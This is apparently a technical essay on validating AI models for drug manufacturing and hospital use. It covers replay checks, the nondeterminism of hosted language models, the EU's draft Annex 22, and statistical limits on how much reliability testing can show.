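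In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the data supply on a model's performance. The model predicts which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. They built it on a research database, but in use it received a faster live feed. After a year, they extracted the same patients' data from the research database and ran the model again. AUROC was 0.783 on the research data and 0.767 on the live feed. The patients and the model were the same, so the difference came from the data supply, though it was small and not statistically significant.

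The individual inputs differed more than that average suggests. Of 8,070 inputs, 77 percent differed between the feeds at least once, and 20 percent differed on more than 1 percent of patient-days. The two feeds processed the same location codes differently. On 10 of 356 days, the live system did not run. In 46 hospital stays, the two risk scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of these stays included many days without a live score.

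Such faults rarely produce an error message. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, lists several found while testing a model on outside data. The researchers had filled in missing values differently in training and in use, which changed AUROC by 0.13, and had matched two laboratory tests to the wrong identifiers. The software ran normally, and they found the faults only by checking the files.

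Empty fields are just as easy to miss. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a practitioner recalls an input that had been arriving empty, which they noticed only because the model was processing fewer cases than usual. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* reports unexpectedly high levels of missing data when a Danish team connected its leukaemia model to the health record, but the team had designed the model to handle missing data and indicate its confidence. This design is useful for patients, but it could also hide a broken connection, so an installer should count the blanks in each field rather than wait for poor predictions.

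The triage summariser's most likely faults are in the text it receives. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes systems that silently cut off long inputs, and document indexes that go out of date without anyone noticing for weeks. It suggests a warning when the input exceeds 85 percent of the model's input limit. During IQ, the hospital could submit a record longer than the limit and check whether the software warns the nurse or silently drops the oldest pages.

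### The replay check

Mahmood and colleagues ask suppliers to provide a reference dataset, the performance to expect on it, and tolerance limits for both installation and upgrades. From this the plant can build a replay check, which compares the same inputs at the supplier and on site. For the vial inspector, it could work like this:

1. The supplier chooses 500 unprocessed pictures covering each type of defect and good vials, including some with scores close to the threshold. It records a fingerprint of each file.
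2. The supplier runs them on the approved version and saves every score and decision, along with the full inventory.
3. Before anyone runs the set on site, the plant and supplier agree a tolerance. They might allow scores to differ by 0.001 to cover rounding, but allow no accept or reject decision to change.
4. Plant staff run the same files through the installed system, starting before any cropping or resizing, and at the speed of normal production.
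5. They compare the results picture by picture.
6. If any result falls outside the tolerance, they investigate and correct the cause, then run the whole set again and keep both results.

The comparison in step 5 has to be picture by picture because errors can cancel out in an average. If the installed model misses five cracks that it found at the supplier but finds five that it missed there, sensitivity stays the same. At Michigan, the AUROC differed by only 0.016 despite the 46 stays with very different scores.

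To find the cause of a difference, staff can save the output of each processing step and look for the first one that does not match. Suzuki did this by comparing fingerprints of the outputs after changing the GPU. Ordinary text was unchanged, but the system read some scanned pages differently and retrieved different passages for some items. For the vial inspector, if the cropped pictures match but the scores don't, the fault is probably in the model, its software or the GPU.

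The size of the set limits what the check can find. If a fault alters one decision in a hundred, a random set of 100 pictures has about a 37 percent chance of containing no affected pictures (0.99^100). With 500 pictures, the chance falls below 1 percent. Including borderline pictures also helps, because a small shift in score changes those decisions first.

A replay check should catch a wrong model file, a missing processing step or an incorrect threshold. It cannot show that the model performs well, because a model that misses hairline cracks at the supplier will also miss them on site, and the results will match. It also bypasses the cameras. Kwong and colleagues could have replayed their original JPEG files in the clinic and obtained the expected scores without learning that the clinic's pictures were PNG files.

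The plant can include the cameras in the check by sending a set of physical vials to the supplier and photographing the same vials on its own line. The tolerance would have to be wider because loose particles move between pictures, although cracks and badly seated stoppers do not. Breast screening units already scan a standard test object. Mackenzie and colleagues compared two images of the same test object, taken five months apart on the same machine, and saw higher contrast after an update to the machine's software and processing settings.

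For the summariser, hospital staff could register a few invented patients, such as one with an old allergy and one with a weight entered in pounds, then compare what reaches the model with what they typed. They could also follow the Michigan method by comparing the live feed with a later extract for the same patients.

### Models that the supplier hosts

The hospital can complete only part of the inventory for the summariser. It can save its own prompt, documents and settings, but it cannot fingerprint the model file, see which GPU handled a request, or tell whether the supplier has switched to a lower numerical precision to save money.

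Version pinning helps with this, because the hospital requests a specific dated model instead of a general name that the supplier can point to a newer version. But pinning depends on the supplier keeping its promise, and it may not cover the software and hardware around the model. Suzuki cites cases in which a hosted model's behaviour changed while its identifier stayed the same.

The service used to reach a model can also affect its answers. Suzuki sent identical requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services. Within one day, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave varying answers to 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic's own service but to only 2 through Amazon's. One Google model's labels were consistent within each day, but overnight one label changed through one service and two changed through the other. Suzuki could not determine why. A hospital should at least record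 which service it uses and run its replay check on more than one day.

That check also needs a different tolerance. Suzuki found that the label for at least one request changed on repetition in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service, so the hospital cannot insist on identical text. It could instead list the facts each test summary must contain, such as allergies and blood thinners, and count how often they are missing. Repeating the check weekly might reveal an unannounced change, but only a fairly large one. In fifty summaries, the hospital would expect one omission at a rate of 2 percent and about five at 10 percent, but it would probably miss a rise from 2 to 3 percent.

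Eventually the supplier will withdraw the pinned version. Suzuki notes that suppliers retire hosted models with a few months' notice, whereas EU rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation for medical devices for at least ten years, and fifteen for implants. A drug plant can run an old steriliser for as long as it can get spare parts, but the hospital has to switch to a new model by the supplier's deadline and pay for retesting, even if the old model worked well.

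A contract can reduce the problem. The hospital could ask for a minimum period of availability, notice of changes to the surrounding software as well as to the model, and several months with the old and new versions running side by side. These terms would give the hospital time to repeat its checks before it has to switch. It would still depend on the supplier to accept them and to report changes honestly.

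Running its own copy would give the hospital much more control, but it would need staff who can maintain the servers and a model with downloadable parameters. Suzuki ran such a model in a software mode designed to give the same answer regardless of how many requests arrive at once, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical. In a separate test with several requests at a time, this mode took 18 percent longer.

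Even a local copy can become hard to run as it originally did, because the GPU may go off the market long before the hospital can discard its records. Suzuki recommends archiving the model, drivers and software with the records, and listing every result that changes on new hardware. The hospital should also save each summary as the nurse saw it, since it may later be unable to reproduce the text.

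## Operational qualification: operating ranges, worst cases and repeatability

Once plant staff know exactly which system they have installed, they can start testing how it behaves. Nobody can test a machine under every condition it will face, so operational qualification (OQ) relies on the inference that a machine that works at the limits of a few known settings will also work between them. The European Commission's Annex 15 names only the upper and lower limits and the worst case as conditions for testing.

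The inference is sound for the steriliser. The fifteen-minute cycle has a killing power of 15 at the bottom of the permitted range, 121.1 °C, and about 30 at the top, 124.1 °C. Temperatures in between give intermediate values, because more heat always kills more spores. If the spores die at the bottom of the range, in the coldest part of the chamber and with the hardest load, an engineer has no reason to repeat the test at 122 and 123 °C. The top of the range needs a separate check only because heat can damage the drug.

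This reasoning assumes that only a few settings matter, chiefly temperature, time and load, that engineers know the limits of each one, and that the result changes smoothly with the settings, so there are no failures between two good results. The last assumption is sometimes false for ordinary machines. A centrifuge can run quietly at low speed and at full speed but shake at a speed in between, where it resonates. Engineers understand resonance, though, so they know to look for it.

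Testing only the extremes is called bracketing. The European Commission uses the term for process validation, where a firm that makes tablets in several strengths may test only the weakest and the strongest if they all have the same or a very similar composition. PIC/S requires a documented scientific justification, so the firm has to know why the middle strengths will behave like the extremes before it can skip them. PIC/S also warns that the firm may need extra tests later, during routine production.

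### Why the inference weakens for a trained model

The vial inspector has more variables to test than a steriliser. A process expert might list lamp brightness, lamp angle, focus, exposure time, line speed, the vial's position, the glass supplier, the fill level, the tint of the liquid and the number of bubbles. Testing all ten at three levels each (low, middle and high) gives 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. If each combination took ten minutes to set up and run, the plant would need about 410 days of non-stop testing.

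Bracketing would cut this to the two extremes of each setting, or 1,024 combinations, about a week's work. But it would be valid only if the model responded smoothly between those extremes. If the lamp can tilt between 30 and 60 degrees, the model might find a crack in the vial's shoulder at both limits but accept the vial at 45 degrees, where a reflection covers the crack. It is also hard to say which extreme is the worst case, because a dim lamp may hide fibres and a bright one may cause glare that hides cracks.

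The ten settings are also only the expert's summary of what can vary. The model receives a picture of perhaps a million pixels, and a fingerprint on the glass or an oddly shaped bubble can change that picture without changing any of the ten settings. Text is even harder to test, because the hospital can try the shortest and longest patient records, but their content has no upper or lower limit.

Small changes to an input can have large effects. For example, a barely visible change in image sharpness quadrupled a mammography system's recalls. A fixed threshold can produce a jump like this even when scores change smoothly. Suppose the vial inspector rejects every vial that scores above 0.60, and 300 of 10,000 good vials score between 0.58 and 0.60. If a new lamp raises every score by 0.02, the line ejects 300 more good vials. A tester who checks the scores as well as the decisions could predict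 this failure, which would otherwise appear sudden.

Wording can matter as much. The deviation-rating tool described in Pharmaceutical Online underrated serious events at the packaging site because the reports lacked the words it recognized.

In Suzuki's test, swapping the GPU changed 34 of the language model's labels. Thirty of these were among the 650 items for which the model received exactly the same text, so rounding alone changed them. For the other 126 items, the new GPU also changed which passages the system retrieved, but only four labels changed. Different text therefore did not clearly make a label more likely to change, though the numbers are small and the passages may have differed only slightly. Suzuki did not test deliberate rewording, so a hospital would have to measure the effect of rewording on its own records.

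### Covering the range in other ways

Before testing, the plant can enclose the camera to keep out daylight, fix the lamp's angle, and buy glass from one supplier. Each step removes a setting or narrows its range, which makes the vial inspector a little more like the steriliser. The hospital can't do this because it doesn't control which patients arrive or how other doctors wrote their notes.

Clause 5.1 of the draft Annex 22 requires test data that include every subgroup in the intended use and all common and rare variations. The plant would test cracks, fibres and stoppers separately, and perhaps each glass supplier too. Subgroup testing is probably the most useful of the substitutes because it measures performance on real vials, but it covers only the subgroups somebody thought of. The model may find 95 percent of cracks overall but miss most of those hidden under the metal cap's rim,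 and the plant won't notice unless it has listed them separately.

Heat maps can help find such gaps. Under clauses 8.1 and 8.2, PIC/S has firms record which features of a picture led to each decision, and review them before approving the test results. Suppose most of the cracked vials in the training pictures came from one tray that also left a faint scuff on the glass. The model could learn to detect the scuff, and it would pass any test that used vials from the same tray. A heat map that highlights the scuff instead of the crack would expose the problem.

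**Perturbation tests.** In these, staff take inputs with known answers, change one thing at a time, and see when the decision changes. For the vial inspector:

1. Staff photograph 200 vials, including some with cracks and fibres, at normal lamp brightness.
2. They dim the lamp in steps of 5 percent and photograph the same vials at each step.
3. They record the scores as well as the decisions, and note where the first decisions change.
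4. They set the operating limit well above that point, and fit a light sensor that stops the line if the lamp falls below it.

If the first decisions change at 75 percent brightness, the plant might set the limit at 85 percent. PIC/S describes OQ as establishing suitable ranges for a machine's critical variables, and this test does that for brightness. Staff still have to test the brightness levels in between, since they cannot assume a smooth response.

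Dimming the pictures on a computer would be much quicker, but the draft might not allow it. Clause 5.6 advises against generating test data, "e.g. by means of generative AI", and requires a full justification from any firm that does. It is unclear whether a darkened copy of a real picture counts as generated. A real lamp may also change colour as it dims, which a simple edit would not reproduce. A plant could use edited pictures to find the settings that matter and then confirm the limits on the line.

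For the triage summariser, staff could make changes that should not affect the summary, such as reordering the notes, adding a spelling mistake, or replacing "blood thinner" with "warfarin". They should also make changes that must affect it, such as replacing "takes warfarin" with "stopped warfarin last year". Otherwise, a model that ignored the medication list would pass. Suzuki made a similar check. Of 20 questions put to the system about more than one device, 19 received different labels for different devices, so the system was not giving the same answer to everything.

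**Combinatorial coverage.** Testing one setting at a time misses faults that occur only when two conditions combine, such as a dim lamp and a fast line. Testing all 59,049 combinations would catch them, but covering every pair takes far fewer runs. Ten settings with three levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 405 in all. A single run covers 45 of these, and fifteen well-chosen runs of ten minutes each can cover all 405 in one afternoon.

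The method can still miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine. There are 3,240 three-way combinations, and fifteen runs can cover at most 1,800 of them, so at least 44 percent remain untested. The method also covers only the settings on the list, so fifteen successful runs would not show how the system handles fingerprints. The plant should probably use it anyway, because it takes so few runs.

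The plant can add software that flags pictures unlike those used in training, instead of testing every possible picture. One common design compares the model's internal description of a new picture with its descriptions of the training pictures, and flags the new picture if none is close. Such software might have caught the problem at the packaging site.

The detector is less suited to catching a rare defect. A picture of a new kind of crack may look almost entirely familiar because the crack covers only a few pixels, while slightly greener glass could cause the detector to flag every vial in a harmless batch. The detector therefore needs its own OQ. Staff could show it vials of another product and pictures taken through a smeared lens, then count how many it flags. They should also count false alarms. At 300 vials a minute, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent sends 180 vials an hour for manual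 inspection.

The draft itself requires less on this point. Clause 10.4 requires regular monitoring, including measures of drift, to check whether inputs remain within the intended use. That should detect a gradual change in the glass, but not necessarily a single unusual vial.

### When the model should answer "undecided"

Under clause 9 of the draft, the system logs the model's confidence score for each prediction, where this applies, and the firm sets an appropriate threshold. If confidence is very low, the firm should consider having the model output "undecided". For example, the vial inspection model could reject vials that score above 0.6, accept those below 0.2, and send the rest to a human inspector.

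The plant needs to decide before the test how it will count the undecided vials. Suppose it runs 100 cracked vials, and the model rejects 80, accepts 5 and leaves 15 undecided:

| How the plant counts the 15 | Cracked vials found |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 80 of 85 (94%) |
| Counts them as missed | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Has inspectors check them, finding 90% | 93 or 94 of 100 |

With a pass mark of 90 percent for cracks, the system would pass or fail depending on the method. The last row is the fairest because it describes how the whole line will perform. But it assumes that inspectors judge these 15 vials as accurately as others, and vials that are hard for a model to classify may also be hard for people. The plant should give the undecided vials to its inspectors and measure the result.

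A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. If the model gives many vials a score of 0.9, about 90 percent of them should be defective. Staff can check this on the test vials, but the check does not carry over to pictures unlike the test set, where the plant most needs a warning. A low score can flag a vial that is ambiguous to the model, but it will not flag a crack that the model classifies as a reflection with high confidence.

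Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the probability a language model assigns to its next word does not measure whether a statement is true, so a false sentence can be fluent and have high probability. An "undecided" answer depends on the model recognising that it doesn't know, and Drapeau says this is the ability in question.

A check outside the model can catch some unsupported answers. In Suzuki's system, the language model can answer "Cannot determine", and it did so for 324 of the 776 items. A separate rule then searches the source document for each quotation, and it changed another 32 answers to "Cannot determine". The rule works even when the model is confident, but it cannot check whether a genuine quotation supports the conclusion drawn from it. The system also leaves a lot of work for people, because 46 percent of the items ended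 up undecided.

The hospital could write a similar rule for the summariser. The software would check that the summary names every drug on the patient's medication list, and warn the nurse if one is missing. This would catch an omitted blood thinner if the drug is on the list, but not if it appears only in a letter from another hospital.

Another option is to run the same request several times and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This catches cases where the model is nearly evenly split between answers. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, the answers will agree and the nurse will get no warning.

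### Identical output and correct output

OQ also has to show that a machine gives consistent results. The draft Annex 22 makes consistency a condition for using AI models in critical work, meaning work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For such work, PIC/S limits the draft to static models with deterministic output, and says that firms should not use models that keep learning or that may respond differently to identical inputs. It therefore concludes that the draft does not cover generative AI or large language models, and that firms should not use them for critical work. Firms may still use them for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output.

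A deterministic system can still be wrong. For example, a vial inspection system that accepts every vial is deterministic, but it misses every defective one. A language model may word its summary differently each time and still include every important fact.

Determinism makes testing much easier. If the model always gives the same score to the same picture, one run shows how it will score that picture until the system changes. After a change, staff can run the pictures again and attribute any difference to the change. With a variable system, they need repeated runs just to learn how much it varies, and a few runs reveal little. Suzuki calculates that five identical answers support only 95 percent confidence that the chance of any one answer differing is 45 percent or less.

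However, the condition applies only to identical inputs, and a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, because the vial turns, particles drift and the light flickers. A cracked vial that goes through the line ten times may be rejected eight times and accepted twice, even though the model is deterministic. Whatever rules apply to the model, the plant should therefore send the same physical vials through the line repeatedly, including some close to the threshold, and set a minimum for how often the decisions must agree.

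### An attempt to make a language model deterministic

Suzuki's study (October 2026) measured how much language models vary and then tried to remove the variation. Suzuki first sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments (the seven hosted models, each through two services). Each deployment received every request five times a day for two days.

Every deployment's output varied between runs on at least one request. Within a single day, ten of the 14 deployments changed at least one label, and the least consistent changed its label on 18 of the 70 requests. One request was to check whether a study of a blood glucose meter had included at least two meters and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In five runs on the same day, one model returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" outputs cited different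 studies from the same document.

The quoted evidence varied more than the labels. Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, changed its label on 11 requests but cited different passages on 23. An expert who checks a label against the quoted passages could therefore see different passages on another day, even if the label stays the same.

The obvious settings to change, temperature and the amount of reasoning, did not solve the problem. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and a temperature of zero should make it always choose the likeliest one. Eight deployments did not allow that setting. Google's four allowed it, but according to Google's documentation it has no effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at zero, but four of its labels still changed on one of its two services. Suzuki also reduced the amount of reasoning in the eight deployments that allowed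 it, and the number of requests with changing labels rose in seven of them.

Suzuki then built a system on the company's own hardware with a downloadable model, Gemma 4 31B. The system used a software mode that keeps answers the same regardless of how many requests arrive at once. Without that mode, a GPU that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. With the mode on and eight senders making requests at once, all 350 outputs matched those produced one at a time. With it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests, and the label varied on five.

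The language model was only one source of variation. The system also used GPUs to read scanned pages and to turn passages into lists of numbers for searching. When Suzuki left the page-reading step unprotected, the extracted text changed in 13 of 42 scanned documents. A firm that made only the language model repeatable could still give it different text each time.

With every step protected, Suzuki ran 337 documents through the system, then repeated the run with changes that should not affect the results. These included interrupting the run halfway, reversing the order of the documents, adding and then deleting a document, using a second machine with the same type of GPU, and running it on another day. Every intermediate result and final answer was identical. Four runs on a second set of documents, about infusion pumps, were also identical at every step.

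This is strong evidence that a language-model system can meet the draft's definition of deterministic output, as long as the GPU type and software settings stay the same. The answers may still be wrong, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the result. The result is also little help to a hospital that rents its model, because the supplier decides how to run the model.

### The dispute over excluding language models

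If a language model can be deterministic, the draft's reason for excluding language models does not apply to all of them. The exclusion would still stand because PIC/S names language models explicitly, but it would remain unclear whether other reasons justify it.

Drapeau thinks the draft's focus on variable output misses the main difficulty. Drug makers already control variable processes, such as tests that measure a drug's potency with living cells, and they rely on people, who vary too. Variation is acceptable if a firm can measure it and keep it within bounds. Drapeau sees greater problems in unannounced changes by the supplier, and in a firm's inability to check whether the training data includes its own test cases. A model's explanation of its answer is also just more output, and may not describe how the model reached that answer.

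These objections are stronger than the one about determinism, and Suzuki's method does not answer all of them. A firm that runs its own copy of the model can prevent unannounced changes, but this does not reveal the training data. The firm could avoid much of that problem by testing on confidential records written after the model was trained.

Drapeau would direct more of the testing at the person who checks the output. The draft already allows less testing of a model that only advises a human operator, if the firm monitors the operator's training and consistency. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers can spot a fabricated reference, or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. For the summariser, the hospital could leave an allergy out of some practice summaries and count how many nurses notice. This would be a worst-case test similar to those in OQ, applied to the nurse and the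 software together. If most nurses miss the omission, their review is a weak safeguard.

The simpler rule is still defensible because an inspector can check whether a model gives identical output by running it twice. Deciding whether a firm has reduced a risk enough takes judgement, and the firm that wants to use the model will write the first draft of the risk assessment.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is now reconsidering the exclusion. EMA (2026) told industry representatives in February that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments. Industry associations at the meeting asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses under a robust, risk-based framework, and the regulators took no position. In May, Brendan Cuddy, chair of EMA's working group of inspectors, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters would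 decide whether to replace the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models with one based on a model's impact and how firms can reduce the risk.

EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with the first day open and the second closed for the drafters. Its questions to experts, published in *Good manufacturing practice*, were mostly about guardrails, meaning controls around a model that prevent, detect or contain its errors. EMA asked what evidence would show that guardrails work, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry bodies to lead all six topics. These speakers know the plants well, but the members of their organisations want the exclusion relaxed.

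EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but none appears to be public yet. In February EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027. According to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors' work plan calls for sending the final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026, which would fit with publication a few months later.

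The July 2025 draft is still the latest public text. A plant that buys the vial inspector can plan its OQ around this draft with little risk, because nobody is proposing to exclude static, deterministic models. Planning to use a language model for a critical task would mean relying on a change that EMA has only said it is considering.

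## Performance qualification: how much evidence a trial in normal use can give

Operational qualification (OQ) covers only a small part of what a trained model may encounter, so more of the evidence has to come from performance qualification (PQ), in which the system does its ordinary work. PIC/S expects PQ to last long enough to include whatever happens in normal operation, such as stoppages, adjustments, staff changes, restocking and the change of seasons. The firm has to document why it chose that period. Staff also take more samples than usual during PQ. For example, they may need to check the product every fifteen minutes instead of every hour.

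The steriliser's PQ took thirteen heated cycles. The plant can calculate how many vials it needs for the vial inspector's PQ, but the calculation depends on conditions that are easy to violate in an ordinary trial.

### How many cases without a failure

A model's reliability, R, is the chance that it handles a single case correctly. If the cases are independent, its chance of handling n in a row correctly is R^n. A model that finds 95 percent of defective vials has a 60 percent chance of finding ten out of ten, but slightly less than a 5 percent chance of finding 59 out of 59. A worse model has an even smaller chance. So if a model finds all 59, the plant can say with 95 percent confidence that the model is at least 95 percent reliable.

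For any other confidence C, the plant sets R^n equal to 1 − C, which is the risk it accepts of passing a model that isn't good enough. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of cases:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95 percent confidence, rounding up, the numbers are:

| Reliability to show | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
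| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases. Zanon Diaz and colleagues call the formula the success-run theorem and give 95 percent confidence and 99 percent reliability as typical values for high-risk inspections. Meeting those values requires testing 299 defective items without missing any.

They explain 95 percent confidence as meaning that 95 percent of repeated validations would correctly confirm the method's performance. That is too generous, because the formula limits only the chance of passing a bad model, and a good model can still fail often. A model with 99.9 percent reliability, which misses a tenth as many defects as the plant's limit, would still miss at least one of 299 defective vials about a quarter of the time. If the plant allows one miss, it needs 473 defective vials, and the same model passes 92 percent of the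 time. The extra vials are probably worth it, provided the plant sets the allowance before the test.

Allowing some misses also makes more sense when the pass mark comes from human performance. In the invented example used for design qualification, inspectors found 90 percent of cracked vials. A model that finds only 85 percent in the long run would still find at least 90 of 100 about one time in ten, so a score of 90 doesn't show that it matches the inspectors. To show with 95 percent confidence that it finds at least 90 percent, the model has to find at least 96 of the 100. Clause 5.2 of PIC/S's draft Annex 22 requires the test set and every subgroup in it to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence". It gives no figure, so the plant has to choose one and defend it.

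### Finding enough defective vials

All 299 cases must be defective vials, because a good vial can't show whether the model misses defects. If 0.5 percent of its vials are defective, the plant needs about 59,800 vials to get 299 natural defects. At 300 vials a minute, the line produces that many in under three and a half hours.

Finding out which vials are defective takes much longer. The plant can't rely on the model for this, and a single inspector will miss some defects. Clause 5.3 requires a labelling process that ensures a very high degree of correctness, and suggests independent checks by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. Two experts spending ten seconds each on every vial would need more than 330 hours in total. To show 99.99 percent reliability, the plant would need about six million vials and 33,000 hours of expert time.

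Seeding, which means adding defective vials on purpose, greatly reduces the number of vials the test needs. Zanon Diaz and colleagues cite an industry guide that recommends making 25 to 50 percent of the test items defective. The guide also recommends mixing borderline and obvious defects, and using artificial ones where real ones are unavailable. At 50 percent, the plant needs only 598 vials in total. Seeding fits the existing rules for equipment, because PIC/S accepts suitable simulated material in PQ.

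The artificial defects have to resemble real ones, though. If a technician cracks every vial with the same tool, the model may find all 299 cracks and still miss the finer ones that form when vials knock together on the line. The plant could save real defective vials for several months before the trial, make artificial ones only for the types it lacks, and report the two groups separately. It should not use the supplier's cracked vials if the supplier trained the model on them, because Clause 6.4 rules out reusing such objects in the final test unless their features are independent.

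Seeding also distorts any measure that depends on how common defects are, such as precision (the share of ejected vials that are defective), which the draft lists among its suggested metrics. A model with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity has a precision of 99 percent when half the vials are defective, but only 31 percent when 0.5 percent are. The plant should use seeded vials to measure missed defects and ordinary production to measure how many good vials the line ejects.

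### How a trial can overstate its evidence

Ten pictures of one cracked vial count as fewer than ten independent cases, because a model that finds the crack in one picture will probably find it in the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pictures per vial and ρ is the correlation between results for the same vial. With 300 pictures of 30 vials and a correlation of 0.5, the plant has the equivalent of about 55 independent cases. Those can show a reliability of about 95 percent, whereas 300 independent cases could have shown 99 percent. Results for different vials can also be correlated, for example if one bent guide rail cracked all of them in the same place.

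A large total can also hide a very small subgroup. Suppose only 10 of the 299 cracks are under the rim of the metal cap. Even if the model finds all ten, the plant has shown only 74 percent reliability for cracks in that position.

The formula also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability always depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A trial of the vial inspector in January may therefore be a poor guide to July, when warm, humid air fogs cold vials. A longer trial covers more conditions, and monitoring after release has to cover the rest.

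**Repeated attempts.** A model that is only 95 percent reliable has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 59-case test. If the supplier is allowed five attempts, with new vials each time, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.95^59)^5, or about 22 percent. With twenty attempts it is 63 percent. Someone who sees only the successful report can't tell how many attempts failed, and so can't tell how weak the evidence is.

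If the supplier improves the model between attempts, the fifth version may be better than the first, but a correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a correction seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing the correction cause a failure. The earlier successes came from a different version, so the count has to start again.

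Retesting a model on the same vials gives weaker evidence than testing it on new ones. If the model misses three cracks and the developers adjust it until it finds them, its next score on those vials mainly shows that it now finds those three. For the same reason, the Toronto team needed new cases after repairing its kidney model.

Clauses 6 and 7 of the draft contain several rules against these problems. The firm can collect test data after training has finished or set them aside before training begins. If it sets them aside, developers must never have had access to them, and the firm has to log every access and keep no copies elsewhere. A person who may have seen the test data can work on the model's training only alongside a colleague who has not. Clause 6.3 requires a record of which data the firm used for testing, when, and how many times. If the model fails, or if the firm leaves out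 some of the test data, clause 7.3 requires the firm to document, investigate and fully justify the failure or omission.

The draft does not say how many attempts are too many, or how the pass mark should change with each one. A plant can set both in its test plan. To allow up to five attempts and keep the total risk of a false pass at 5 percent, it can allow a 1 percent risk for each. The formula then gives 90 defective vials per attempt instead of 59, a modest increase for being able to retry without raising the total risk. The 5 percent limit holds only if the plant also knows about attempts at the supplier's own site, so the contract should require the supplier to report them.

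### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Some systems need a much lower failure rate than a vial inspector does. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program may conclude after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

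t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, it must first run for a billion hours without one. The same reasoning applies roughly to patients. If the triage summariser handles 10,000 patients without a dangerous omission, the hospital has about even odds of getting through the next 10,000 without one. A department that sees 200 patients a day takes fifty days to see 10,000.

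Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

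Testing takes less time for software that receives inputs rarely but runs quickly in a test. In Butler and Finelli's example, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. The hospital could similarly run the summariser on a year of old records in a few days. But someone has to decide whether each summary is right, and that takes far longer than producing it. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubts are now about whether the test set-up and the method of judging the answers can be trusted.

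Despite this limit, a plant can claim less than one non-sterile vial in a million after only thirteen steriliser cycles, because engineers know how fast heat kills spores and can calculate the effect of a longer cycle without testing a million vials. They also build in a margin by running the cycle for longer than the registered minimum. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that such margins depend on an identifiable stress and a smooth response to it, and that software normally has neither. Engineers therefore can't add a similar margin to make sure that the vial inspector finds every crack.

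Other evidence, such as the supplier's track record, can help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the supplier's last ten inspection models all met their requirements. If the hospital or plant starts with no opinion about the supplier's methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past successes, gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next model will too. That leaves about an 8 percent chance that it won't, even assuming that the new model resembles the old ones.

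Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though people often cite their work as setting one. They say it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing a firm can pay for. A plant can show that its vial inspector finds 99 percent of cracks, and perhaps 99.9 percent with good seeded vials. A hospital cannot show by testing alone that a summariser will cause fewer than one death in a million patients. In such a case, Littlewood and Strigini would have people decide openly whether to accept a less strict requirement or go without the system.

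### Silent runs as a counterpart of PQ

The nearest equivalent of PQ for AI is the silent run, in which the system processes live cases but its output is hidden. Like PQ, it tests the installed system on real material over a period of ordinary work. Zanon Diaz and colleagues propose a silent run for inspection models, lasting perhaps two or three months before formal validation, with human inspectors still making every decision. At 300 vials a minute, the plant would inspect 144,000 vials in an eight-hour day, about 720 of them defective. One day would provide enough defects, but the run must last months to cover different glass deliveries, shifts and weather.

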